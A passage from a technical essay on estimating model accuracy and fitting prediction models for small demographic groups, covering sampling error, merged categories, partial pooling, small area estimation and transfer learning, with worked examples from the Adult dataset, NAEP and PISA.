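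Accuracy among high earners still matters to a lender because it is the share of well-paid applicants whom the model classifies correctly, but it is hard to measure for small groups. If American Indian women earn above the income threshold as often as women in general, Adult's test data should include only six or seven who do, so one more or one fewer correct prediction among them changes the measured accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

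Sampling error also makes the lowest-scoring group look worse than it is, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually one that chance has pushed down. If a model were exactly 80% accurate in each of 10 groups, and each group had 100 test records, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 74% on average and the highest about 86%, a 12-point gap due entirely to chance.

### What an "Other" category hides

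When a group is too small to measure, researchers often drop it or merge it with others. Herlihy and colleagues tested a model on 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and race produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Herlihy and colleagues warn that when such groups are left out, harms to them can go undetected.

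A merged category's accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so it mostly reflects the largest group. Konti and colleagues' "other races" category combines the Asian and Pacific Islander, American Indian and "Other" records in the Adult dataset. In the training data, 64% of these people are Asian or Pacific Islander and 19% are American Indian. If accuracy for American Indians fell by 10 points, the merged figure would fall by only 1.9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test group of about 810.

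Pfohl and colleagues merged racial and ethnic categories in their experiments on ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, which used five years of records from California. They counted everyone of Hispanic origin as Hispanic, whatever their race, and kept multiracial people separate. They combined the remaining American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders into a group called "Other". This group made up 8,910 of the 950,197 income records, and 30.4% of its members earned more than $50,000, compared with 50.4% of White people.

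Because of the merger, nobody can tell whether the mismatch between model scores and actual incomes in "Other" on ACSIncome affected American Indians, Pacific Islanders or both. The model could have overestimated one group and underestimated the other, so that the errors partly cancelled. Sampling error was not enough reason to merge the groups. A test on a fifth of the 8,910 records would include about 1,800 people, and even if one group made up only a quarter of them, the standard error of its accuracy would be about two percentage points.

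Pfohl and colleagues also show that group comparisons can mislead when some people are more likely than others to be missing from the data. If the chance of being in the data depends only on features that the model uses, the best model for the data is also the best for the population. This no longer holds if the chance depends on the outcome and the group together. In one of their simulations, the data kept 80% of people with the low outcome in both groups, but only 50% of people with the high outcome in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true chance of the high outcome is 40%, the rate in the data would be 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A model fitted to these data would underestimate both groups, by different amounts, but would look correct on test records selected in the same way. Detecting the error would require outside knowledge of who is missing.

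They recommend supplementing group accuracy with other checks, including whether people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. The best possible model that uses group membership passes this check, even if its accuracy differs between groups. But the check needs more data than measuring accuracy does. Pfohl and colleagues sorted people into 10 bands by score. Doing the same with Adult's test data would leave about six American Indian women per band.

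### Borrowing records to estimate accuracy

A group's accuracy can be estimated with help from other groups' test records, just as its predictions can. Herlihy and colleagues treat each group's measured accuracy Zₐ as a noisy observation and fit a regression to the figures for all groups. The features φₐ describe the group: its race, its age band, its gender, the exact combination of the three, and averages such as the number of hospital visits. The coefficients θ minimise

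Σₐ (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)²/σₐ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where σₐ² is the sampling variance of the group's figure, so large groups count for more. The second part penalises large coefficients. With λ at zero, the regression reproduces every group's own figure, and with a very large λ it gives all groups the same one. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the regression to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

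They tested this on samples of 5,000 from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions, using the full set to calculate nearly exact figures for each group. The regression's estimates were much closer to these than figures calculated from each group's sample alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull every figure towards the average did about as well. The regression improved certainty less, with confidence intervals at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. For the rate of missed readmissions, the intervals were so wide that a test detected no differences between groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to show whether the model served every group equally well.

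Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, describe a group's error as a sum of parts:

error for the group = default + shift for everyone + shift for its sex + shift for its age band + shift for the exact combination

Each shift comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the method estimates the typical size of each kind of shift from the data. It uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for the expected squared error of a set of estimates that does not require the true values, so none of the scarce records have to be set aside to check the estimates. If shifts for exact combinations are typically small, a small group's estimate stays close to what its separate traits imply. In tests, most of the benefit came from the shift for everyone and the shifts for single traits, and adding shifts for pairs of traits made little difference.

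Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on the Adult dataset by estimating the errors of Llama 3 70B, a language model that predicted people's incomes after seeing eight examples. SureMap was significantly more accurate than every other method they tried, and it helped small groups most. They also fitted an income model to Californian ACS records and estimated its error by race, sex and age in each of 50 other states and territories. Sharing information across these places as well as across groups roughly halved the error of a typical place's estimates when only a tenth of the records were available, although it made the estimates worse in two places. They did not score groups with fewer than 40 records, because nobody knew their true error, so the tests give little evidence about the very smallest groups.

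Borrowing information from other groups can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a model is 84% accurate overall, four points less accurate for American Indians and six points more accurate for women. Adding these differences gives 86% for American Indian women. If the model is right about 48 of 60 of them in the test data, or 80%, SureMap will report a figure between 80% and 86%. This is a better guess on average, but it understates the problem if the model really is less accurate for these women than their separate traits suggest. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, so they advise reading them with confidence intervals.

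Another approach also uses people whose outcomes are unknown. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSME (semi-supervised model evaluation), which starts from the scores that several models give the same people. People with the outcome tend to have a different pattern of scores from people without it. SSME estimates both patterns from all the scores, using the few known outcomes to tell which is which. It then calculates each remaining person's probability of having the outcome and measures the models against outcomes drawn from those probabilities.

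In a test on Boston hospital records, with 20 known outcomes and 1,000 unknown, SSME reduced the error in estimates of performance by race by a factor of 2.6, compared with using the known outcomes alone. The factor was 5.3 for estimates by sex and 2.4 by age. A simpler method that adjusts each model's probabilities did almost as well by race, reducing error by a factor of 2.4. Across the main tests, SSME's advantage over using known outcomes alone fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 known outcomes to 1.6 with 100.

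SSME could help a lender that has records of many applicants from a small group but has verified few of their incomes. It can't help if the group has few applicants. It also uses the same relationship between scores and outcomes for everybody, so it would miss errors that arise when that relationship differs for a group, as it did for Pfohl and colleagues' "Other" group.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) presents a newer method that combines both kinds of borrowing. It corrects each group's figure using model predictions, then smooths the results with the Fay-Herriot model, which government statisticians use for small areas. The paper also addresses how much to smooth, which earlier work had left open, by scoring smoothed and unsmoothed estimates on data held out from the fit. Selecting a method by the paper's corrected score worked as well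 as selecting one with a separate validation sample, and the score estimated the chosen method's error far more accurately.

### Are prediction ranges right for every group?

Some models predict a range of answers for each person instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of people whose true answer falls within their range. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested such ranges on 4,591 people from a Pew survey. The models predicted, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative each person expected AI's impact to be, and the researchers checked coverage in 12 groups defined by race and education.

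They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of the ranges using records held out from training. Each of these calibration records gets a score for how poorly the true answer fits the model's prediction. The method finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores fall below, and a new person's range then includes every answer that scores below it. This guarantees that the ranges contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average across everyone, but not within any particular group.

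Rafe and Das repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. With boosted trees, weighted coverage was 90.5% overall. Average coverage by group ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian or other" category with some college education, a 5.6-point gap. Within a single split, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups was much larger, averaging 13.5 points.

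Most of that 13.5-point difference is probably chance. If every group's true coverage were 90%, test groups of these sizes, from about 32 people to 355, would still differ by about 12 points in a typical split. Without survey weights, Rafe and Das measured a difference of 11.5 points. Even the figure for Black graduates comes from only 151 people and has a standard error of almost three points. Still, all four groups that averaged below 90% were Black or Hispanic, which suggests that part of the shortfall is real.

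The standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which guarantees 90% coverage within every group. But with 32 calibration records, the threshold is the third-highest score, so a few unusual people can change it a lot. Separate thresholds raised coverage for Black graduates to 92.5%, but they also made the ranges 0.44 answers longer and widened the average difference within a split to 14.7 points. Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds do not reliably make coverage fairer.

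Rafe and Das's group averages are more favourable to separate thresholds, which narrowed the spread between groups' average coverage from 5.6 points to 3.8, with no group averaging below 89.7%. But coverage became less predictable in any one sample, which matters to a polling organisation that has only one sample to set its thresholds from. Rafe and Das also tried placing each group's threshold between its own value and the overall one, closer to the overall one for smaller groups. This gave the narrowest spread of averages, 3.4 points, and the smallest difference within a split, 13.3 points, while lengthening the ranges by only 0.01 answers on average.

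## One model for everyone, one per group, or something in between?

The choice Rafe and Das faced with their thresholds also arises for the prediction model. A researcher can fit one pooled model to everybody's records, fit a separate model to each group's records, or combine the two through partial pooling.

### Pooled and separate models

A pooled model can either ignore group membership (a group-blind model) or use it as one more feature (a coupled model). In a linear model, coupling gives each group its own intercept but keeps the other coefficients the same for everyone. Separate models let every coefficient differ. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) call these decoupled classifiers in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, and point out that for linear models, fitting separately is the same as adding interaction terms, which multiply group membership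 by each of the other features.

They illustrate the difference with an invented population in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly, but a positive value means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. The best group-blind model is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Adding group membership as a feature only shifts the intercept, so no single linear model can be more than 50% accurate for both groups. Two separate models would make no mistakes.

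Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest difference, over all possible populations, between the error of the best coupled model and the error of the best separate models. They prove it is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. This is a worst case, and the difference is much smaller in most real populations. A decision tree with no size limit has no cost of coupling, because it can divide people by group first and then apply different rules to each group.

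Separate models also allow a researcher to choose the models for all groups together. The researcher fits several classifiers for each group, which differ in how many people they predict "yes" for, and then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss. This loss can include a penalty for differences between groups. If the penalty is too heavy, making predictions worse for one group can lower the loss without improving them for anyone. Suppose the errors are 10% and 20%, and the loss is a quarter of their sum plus three quarters of their difference, which gives 0.15. Raising the first group's error to 20% would lower the loss to 0.10. Dwork and colleagues show that this happens whenever the difference gets more than half of the total weight.

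### When does splitting help?

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare separate models with a group-blind one. They define the benefit of splitting as

(worst group's error under the best group-blind model) − (worst group's error under the best separate models)

With unlimited data, the benefit of using separate models instead of one group-blind model can't be negative, because each separate model could copy the group-blind one. The size of the benefit depends on how much the chance of the outcome differs between groups for people with the same features, and on how similar the groups' features are.

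Suppose two groups have the same mix of ages, occupations and working hours, and that for every combination of these, 50% of one group and 30% of the other have high incomes. The best group-blind model would estimate 40% and be off by 10 points for both groups, while separate models would estimate both rates correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that when the features have the same distribution in both groups, the benefit of separate models is half the average difference between the groups' true probabilities, or 10 points in this example.

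Suppose instead that one group works only on farms and the other only in offices. A sufficiently flexible group-blind model could learn one rule for farm workers and another for office workers, so it would do as well as separate models. Splitting therefore helps most when groups have similar features but different best models. This fits Pfohl and colleagues' finding that race and ethnicity improved predictions much more on ACSPublicCoverage than on ACSIncome.

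A single model for everyone has to be flexible enough to fit each group. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, two groups sit at opposite ends of a scale. In the left-hand group, people above the group's centre have the outcome, and in the right-hand group, people below its centre do. A model with a single cutoff misclassifies at least half of one group. When the groups are far apart, a model that can predict the outcome within an interval classifies almost everyone correctly. Linear models are therefore likely to gain more from splitting by group than neural networks or large decision trees are.

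Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 public datasets, using a yes-or-no feature in each as a stand-in for a demographic trait. Splitting helped little wherever the two groups' best models were similar. It helped a lot in the two datasets where the best models clearly differed but the features were similar. Where both the models and the features differed, splitting always noticeably improved logistic regression, but on some datasets it did little for decision trees. Every group had at least 8,000 records, so the tests don't show whether splitting helps groups as small as American Indian women in Adult.

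### Splitting with 50 records

Splitting is guaranteed not to hurt only if we know each group's best model, and 50 records are not enough to find it. With 20 features, Mourtada's formula gives a model fitted to 50 people a variance of (20/29)σ², or about 0.69σ². The pooled model has almost no variance, so a separate model is more accurate only if the pooled model's bias adds more than 0.69σ² to the error. That means a typical error from bias of more than 0.83σ, or about $16,600 if the noise in yearly earnings were $20,000.

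Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on the benefit of splitting when data are limited, and in that case it can be negative. Their bounds include an uncertainty term that depends on the number of records n in the smaller group:

4√((2D·ln(6n) + 2·ln(8/δ))/n)

D measures the model's flexibility and is 21 for a linear classifier with 20 features and an intercept. δ is the probability that the bounds fail. With 50 records and δ at 5%, the term is about 8.9. Errors in this setup can't exceed 1, so the bounds rule nothing out. Even for White men, with 19,174 records, the term is 0.65, which is too large to settle whether they should have their own model. In practice, researchers have to compare the models on test data.

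Dwork and colleagues did this with linear regression on more than 40 public datasets, with between 100 and 10,000 records in each of two groups. On a number of them, the coupled model clearly beat separate models that used only each group's own records. The researchers therefore added the other groups' records at a reduced weight θ, choosing the model that minimises

n_g·(error on the group) + θ·n_others·(error on the other groups)

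When θ is 0, each group's model uses only that group's records, and when θ is 1, every record counts equally. For American Indian women in Adult, a weight of 1/256 would make the other 32,442 records count as about 127, roughly the same as the group's own 119. Dwork and colleagues chose the weight for each group by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. With this weighting, decoupling reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. In their theory, the best weight is zero once a group has enough records of its own, and the number needed is larger when the groups are more alike.

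Fitting different models for different groups is not always legal or practical. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid it for decisions such as hiring, even if only the weights on the features differ. Partial pooling would run into the same rules, because it also gives each group its own coefficients. Dwork and colleagues add that group membership can be ambiguous, and that the case for splitting does not settle which combinations of traits should get their own model. In medicine, *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends assessing whether separate models by race are ethical and feasible if making one model fair would reduce accuracy too much for some racial groups. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) presents models customised for particular ethnic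 and age groups, which increased the share of rarer-outcome cases caught in underrepresented groups by up to 38%.

### Partial pooling

The simplest use of partial pooling is to estimate a group's average. Suppose the 46 divorced, separated or widowed people of "Other" race in Adult have an average education level of 9.0 on the dataset's 16-level scale, while the average across groups is 10.1. These figures, and the variances below, are illustrative.

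Either average could be wrong as an estimate of the group's true average. The group's own average is unbiased but has a sampling variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of education within the group. The overall average hardly varies from sample to sample, but the group may really be different. Let τ² be the variance of the groups' true averages around the overall one. If an estimate gives weight w to the group's own average and 1 − w to the overall average, its expected squared error is

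w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·τ²

Raising w increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive the same weight as the starting point for a method of combining related economic studies.

If σ is 2.5 and τ² is 0.25, the sampling variance for 46 people is 6.25/46, or 0.136. The weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.136), or 0.65, and the estimate is 0.65 × 9.0 + 0.35 × 10.1, or about 9.4. If the group had as many members as White men (19,174), the weight would be 0.9987 and the estimate would be 9.001.

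The weight also equals n/(n + σ²/τ²). σ²/τ² is 25 here, so partial pooling is equivalent to adding 25 imaginary people to the group, each with the overall average. They change the estimate a lot for a group of 46 and hardly at all for a group of 19,174. The table applies the same numbers to several groups in Adult. "Typical error" is the square root of the expected squared error, in education levels.

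| Group | Records | Weight on own average | Typical error, own average only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced, separated or widowed, "Other" race | 46 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| American Indian women | 119 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 346 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Black women | 1,555 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| White men | 19,174 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

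Using the overall average for everyone would give a typical error of 0.50 in every group, so partial pooling beats both extremes. But the improvement for American Indian women is small, because 119 records are enough to estimate one average well. Partial pooling can help more when a model has 79 coefficients to estimate, which is far too many for 119 records.

In practice, τ² must be estimated from the data. If the observed averages of many groups of 46 people had a variance of 0.386, sampling error would account for 0.136 of it, and the remaining 0.25 would be the estimate of τ². This method works well with dozens of groups but poorly with five.

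Partial pooling must also estimate the overall average from the data. In Fairall and Glinnan's formula, each group's share in that average is proportional to its weight w, provided the researcher has no prior view of what the average should be. The group of 46 would count 0.65 times as much as White men, whereas in a simple average of all records it would count only 1/417 as much. Partial pooling therefore pulls small groups towards the average group, and not mainly towards the largest one.

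### From averages to coefficients

The same idea applies to the coefficients of a prediction model. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the standard version, the linear mixed model, in which each unit's coefficients are the shared ones plus a departure that averages zero across units. A unit with few or noisy records ends up closer to the shared coefficients. For people who belong to several groups at once, the departure can be divided by trait:

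coefficient for a cell = overall + race shift + gender shift + marital status shift + shifts for pairs of traits + shift for the exact combination

SureMap breaks down a group's error in much the same way. Each kind of shift has its own variance, which plays the role of τ². Suppose each year of age goes with $400 more in earnings overall, with a shift of −$60 for American Indians, −$50 for women and a further +$10 for American Indian women. The age coefficient for American Indian women is then $300. All 311 American Indians in Adult help estimate the first shift, and all 10,771 women help estimate the second. Only the third depends on the 119 American Indian women alone.

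With five races, two genders and three marital groups, each coefficient has 71 shifts, more than twice the number of cells. Ordinary least squares could not estimate them all. Partial pooling can, because for given variances it amounts to minimising

(sum of squared errors) + Σ (σ²/τ_k²)·(shift)²

where τ_k² is the variance for that kind of shift. If τ_k² is tiny, any shift of that kind is very costly and the model is effectively pooled. If τ_k² is huge, shifts cost nothing and every cell has its own model.

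A simulation in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) shows why an approach in between is useful. It has one group of 300 people, another of 100, and 30 features, of which only 10 affect the outcome. Seven of those 10 have the same coefficient in both groups, and the other three have coefficients of 1 in the large group and 3 in the small one. A coupled model predicted poorly for the small group because it could not represent these differences. Separate models did well for the large group but worse for the small one. The paper's method uses interaction terms with a separate penalty for each group, and this added flexibility improved its predictions.

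Mhasawade, Abdur Rehman and Chunara (2020), in *Population-aware Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation via Multi-component Invariant Learning*, tested partial pooling across demographic groups by predicting influenza from four symptoms. They used data from four studies, from the United States, England, Hong Kong and Canada, with 520 to 4,954 observations each. Their model has a set of coefficients for each age group and each gender, and pulls each study's coefficients towards them. For each study in turn, they trained on the other three plus 20% of its own records. They scored models by the chance that a model ranked a random infected person above a random uninfected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

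| Study | Own records only | Partial pooling without age and gender | Partial pooling with age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| England | 0.584 | 0.546 | 0.754 |
| Hong Kong | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
| Canada | 0.712 | 0.680 | 0.814 |

When Mhasawade and colleagues added age and gender as ordinary features to a simpler transfer method, its scores fell in all four studies, so the benefit came from how the model used the two traits. But not every group benefited. In the English study, a model that used only that study's records did slightly better for boys aged 5 to 15 (0.762 against 0.747) and men aged 16 to 44 (0.808 against 0.787). Some subgroup scores for the simpler models were below 0.3, much worse than guessing, which suggests that the subgroups were too small for precise comparisons.

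### Small areas and poststratification

Government statisticians have used partial pooling for decades under the name small area estimation. An "area" can be a county or a demographic group. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes the two-stage model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 as the most common approach. Their paper estimated incomes for small places from census data. In the form given by Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, the estimate for an area is

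γ·(survey average) + (1 − γ)·(regression prediction), with γ = A/(A + D)

D is the sampling variance of the area's own average, and A is the variance of the true averages around the regression's predictions. The weight is the same as before, but the model pulls each area towards what its known characteristics predict instead of towards one overall average. If a regression on the typical age and occupation of the 46 people predicted 9.3 instead of 10.1, the same weight of 0.65 would give an estimate of 9.1. A good regression also leaves less of the difference between areas unexplained, which reduces A and lets the model safely borrow more from other areas.

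Fay and Herriot's model needs only each area's average and standard error, so statisticians can account for survey weights when they calculate those figures. Other versions use individual records, beginning with a 1988 method for estimating county crop areas from survey and satellite data. Another family of models pulls each area's estimate towards those of its neighbours on the map, and researchers use it to estimate child mortality in countries with sparse surveys. For demographic groups, the shifts for shared traits have a similar effect, because the estimate for American Indian women also uses data on American Indian men and on other women.

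Multilevel regression with poststratification, which pollsters use to estimate opinion in small groups, adds a correction for unbalanced samples to partial pooling. The researcher first fits a partially pooled model and predicts the outcome for every cell, such as each combination of race, gender and marital status. The researcher then averages the predictions for a group's cells, weighting each cell by its population rather than its sample size. If N_c is the population of cell c and ŷ_c is its prediction, the group's estimate is Σ N_c·ŷ_c / Σ N_c, summed over its cells.

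Suppose the model predicts that 3% of never-married American Indian women, 25% of married ones and 8% of those divorced, separated or widowed earn more than $50,000. If the three groups make up 30%, 50% and 20% of these women in the sample, the average prediction is 15%. If they make up 40%, 35% and 25% in the population, the correct average is 12%. Weighting by population shares corrects only for traits that are in the model and have known population counts.

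Medical researchers use a similar procedure to find out whether a treatment's effect varies between kinds of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes one-way models, which partially pool across one trait at a time, from global models, which include interactions between the treatment and all the traits at once. A global model estimates each subgroup's effect by averaging its predictions over the subgroup's members (standardisation). The paper cites evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than standard ones.

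### Does shrinkage erase what is distinctive about a group?

The main objection to partial pooling is that shrinkage, the pull towards the overall average, makes distinctive minorities look more like everyone else than they are. The formula for w minimises the average error over all groups, but an individual group can be worse off. Under the condition Fairall and Glinnan derive, partial pooling with the best weight hurts a group if the squared distance between its true average and the overall one exceeds 2τ² + σ²/n.

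For the group of 46, the limit is √0.636, or 0.80 education levels. If the group's true average is 9.0, it lies 1.1 levels below the overall average, and its expected squared error rises from 0.136 to 0.207. If true averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one group of this size in nine is unusual enough to lie beyond the limit, and the researcher can't tell which ones from 46 records each.

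Bhadra and Polson identify the cause as the bell curve itself. With normally distributed differences, the share of weight on the overall average depends only on the sampling variance, so the model shrinks a truly unusual area by the same fraction as one that looks unusual by chance. They replace the bell curve with the horseshoe prior, a distribution that expects most areas to be close to the regression's prediction and a few to be very far from it. For an area far from its prediction, the estimate is then approximately

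(own average) − 2D/(own average − prediction)

so the pull weakens as the distance grows. If the 46 people had an average of 7.1, three levels below the overall one, the bell-curve model would raise it to about 8.2, while the horseshoe would raise it only to about 7.2.

The horseshoe works best when only a few areas are unusual. On Scottish lip cancer data, a model that pulled each district towards its neighbours predicted held-out districts better than the horseshoe did, although the horseshoe identified the districts with exceptionally high and low rates. The horseshoe also can't help a very small group whose difference is moderate, because its pull on a group weakens only when the gap is several standard errors wide. With 10 people, a gap of 1.1 levels is only 1.4 standard errors.

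Researchers who combine clinical trials have dealt with the objection by limiting how much information subgroups borrow from one another. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) lists one method that borrows less the more the subgroups' results differ, and another that sorts subgroups into clusters with similar results and pools only within each cluster. With few patients per subgroup, though, chance can put a subgroup in the wrong cluster.

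### A different amount of borrowing for each coefficient

Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, argue that excessive shrinkage often comes from using a single τ² for everything. Family wealth may have much the same relationship with test scores everywhere, while the gap between immigrant and native students varies widely. They let each coefficient have its own variance:

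β_sk ~ Normal(μ_k, τ_k²)

Here β_sk is the coefficient on feature k in area s, and μ_k is that coefficient's average across areas. The model estimates every τ_k² from the data and borrows more information across areas for features whose coefficients are similar from area to area. The standard model used for comparison gives every area the same coefficients and lets only the intercept vary.

Their motivating case is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American school students. NAEP does not publish a group's average for a state unless at least 62 students from the group took part. This minimum is meant to give the assessment at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In some years, the rule has suppressed results for American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states. Results for Black and Hispanic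 students are missing in 10 to 15 states in each round of testing. The rule gives full weight to an average based on 62 students and none to one based on 61. Under partial pooling, with the earlier ratio σ²/τ² of 25, the weights would be 0.713 for 62 students and 0.709 for 61.

Yavuz and Kaplan could not get NAEP's individual records, so they built an artificial population that matched its published eighth-grade maths results. They drew 100 samples from 10 states that resembled the country as a whole and 100 from 10 states that differed from it most, and estimated averages for state-by-race groups below the 62-student threshold. The table shows the average error in NAEP points (the standard deviation is 40) and how often the 95% intervals contained the true average.

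| Students in the group's sample | Typical states: standard model | Typical states: separate variances | Unusual states: standard model | Unusual states: separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| More than 3, up to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| More than 10, up to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| All groups | 5.2 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
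| Coverage of 95% intervals | 72% | 93% | 50% | 93% |

The standard model's intervals were much too narrow for the distinctive groups that the objection is about. For Asian students in Alaska, about 26 per sample, they contained the true average 2% of the time, compared with 95% for the new method, which uses separate variances. The new method also reduced the average error for this group from 18.6 points to 6.8. For American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina, it raised the share of intervals containing the true average from 0% to 98%.

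But its estimates were less accurate overall, and far less accurate for the smallest groups. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students in Florida, with about two students per sample, the average error rose from 6.8 points to 22.3. If scores within the group vary as much as scores overall, the plain average of two scores would have an error of about 22.6 points, so the method seems to have borrowed almost nothing from other groups. Yavuz and Kaplan found that, overall, it was no more precise than the plain average in this simulation. Its good coverage is therefore weak evidence for borrowing, because a correct interval around the plain average would also contain the truth 95% of the time.

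The artificial population also favoured the standard model. Its coefficients were the same in every state, as that model assumes, and the true averages of the smallest groups were close to the national ones.

Yavuz and Kaplan's second study used real maths scores from 571,251 students in 78 countries who took PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. They divided each country's students into natives, first-generation immigrants and second-generation immigrants, which gave 234 groups of between two and more than 30,000 students. The effect of being a first-generation immigrant varied across countries with a standard deviation of 39 points, compared with only 9 for the effect of family background. The model therefore shared much more information across groups when estimating the effect of family background than when estimating the effect of immigration.

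The true averages are unknown in real data, so Yavuz and Kaplan checked whether each model's interval overlapped the interval from the survey alone. In groups of 30 or fewer, the intervals overlapped 97% of the time for the model with separate variances and 34% of the time for the standard model. The test is lenient, because the survey's intervals for these groups averaged 109 points wide and those from the model with separate variances averaged 79. The two estimates could differ by more than 90 points, almost a full standard deviation of student scores, and the intervals would still overlap. But the model's intervals were 28% narrower than the survey's, so it did gain precision from other countries here. The standard model's intervals were only 6 points wide, even for countries with a handful of immigrant students in the sample.

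Yavuz and Kaplan also fitted an ordinary partially pooled model with coefficients that varied by country, and got nearly identical results. The improvement came from letting the coefficients vary, not from the particular prior they used, which is the distribution that describes which values of τ_k² are plausible before seeing the data. They note that the prior matters more when there are few areas. Adult has only five racial categories, so an estimate of how much a coefficient varies by race would rest on five values, and the choice of prior could largely determine how much the estimates for American Indians draw on data from the other groups.

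Separate variances also don't fully answer the objection about distinctive groups. Each τ_k² applies to all 78 countries, so the model shrinks an unusual country's immigration effect as strongly as a typical country's if the two have equally precise data. In practice, a coefficient's variance reduces shrinkage for an unusual group only if many other groups are also unusual in that coefficient.

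## How does transfer learning adapt a majority model to a small group?

Partial pooling estimates every group's coefficients at once, whereas transfer learning focuses on one target group, such as the American Indian women in Adult. It fits a model to the other groups, called the source groups, then adapts that model using the target group's few records. This works only if adapting the model is easier than learning it from scratch, so every method assumes something about how the groups' models are related. Some assume that only a few coefficients differ between groups, and others assume that every group's coefficients are mixtures of a few common patterns.

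### Correcting a few coefficients

A list of numbers is sparse if most of them are zero. If the target group has the same coefficients as everyone else on all but three features, the list of differences is sparse. The standard tool for estimating sparse lists is the Lasso, which is least squares with the penalty that Herlihy and colleagues used in their regression. It chooses the coefficients b₁ to bₚ to minimise

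(average squared error)/2 + λ·(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

where λ sets the price of a large coefficient. The squared penalty in partial pooling reduces every shift by a certain proportion. The Lasso subtracts a fixed amount, so small coefficients become exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, that amount is λ itself.

Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, use the Lasso twice in a method called Trans-Lasso:

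1. Fit a Lasso to the source and target records together. Its coefficients, w, are precise because there are many records, but they are biased for the target group, because they are close to a weighted average of all the groups' coefficients.
2. Keep w fixed and fit a second Lasso to the target group's records alone, to predict what the first model gets wrong. Its coefficients are the correction, δ, and the final model uses w + δ.

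In their simulations, Li and colleagues set the second λ to √(2·ln(p)/n₀), where n₀ is the number of target records and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For 79 features and 119 American Indian women, this is 0.27. If the features are uncorrelated, the noise in yearly earnings has a standard deviation of $20,000, and ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, the second step treats as zero any estimated difference in the age coefficient smaller than about $420 per year of age.

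If the true age coefficient is $400 for White men and $300 for American Indian women, as in the earlier example, the method will nearly always keep its estimate for American Indian women close to $400. This is sensible, because the standard error of the difference estimated from 119 records is about $140. But if all 79 coefficients differed by as much relative to their features' spread, the differences would together add about 0.33σ² to the error, and the second step would detect few or none of them.

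### What the correction saves

For exactly sparse differences, Li and colleagues analyse a variant that reverses the order. It first estimates how each source group differs from the target group, uses the result to correct that source group's records, and then fits one model to all the corrected records. The order matters when there are several source groups. If each of nine groups differs from the target on three coefficients, but not the same three, their average may differ on 27. The error of the variant's coefficients is, up to a constant factor,

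s·ln(p)/(n_A + n₀) + h·ln(p)/n₀

Here n_A is the number of source records, s is the number of features that affect the outcome, and each source group differs from the target group in at most h coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

For American Indian women in Adult, the first part is about 0.01, even if all 79 features matter. If three coefficients differ, the second part is 3·ln(79)/119, or about 0.11. Estimating all 79 coefficients from scratch gives an error on the scale of 79/119, or about 0.66. The table compares the two approaches for several groups, leaving out the small first part.

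| Group | Records | Correcting 3 coefficients | Estimating all 79 afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
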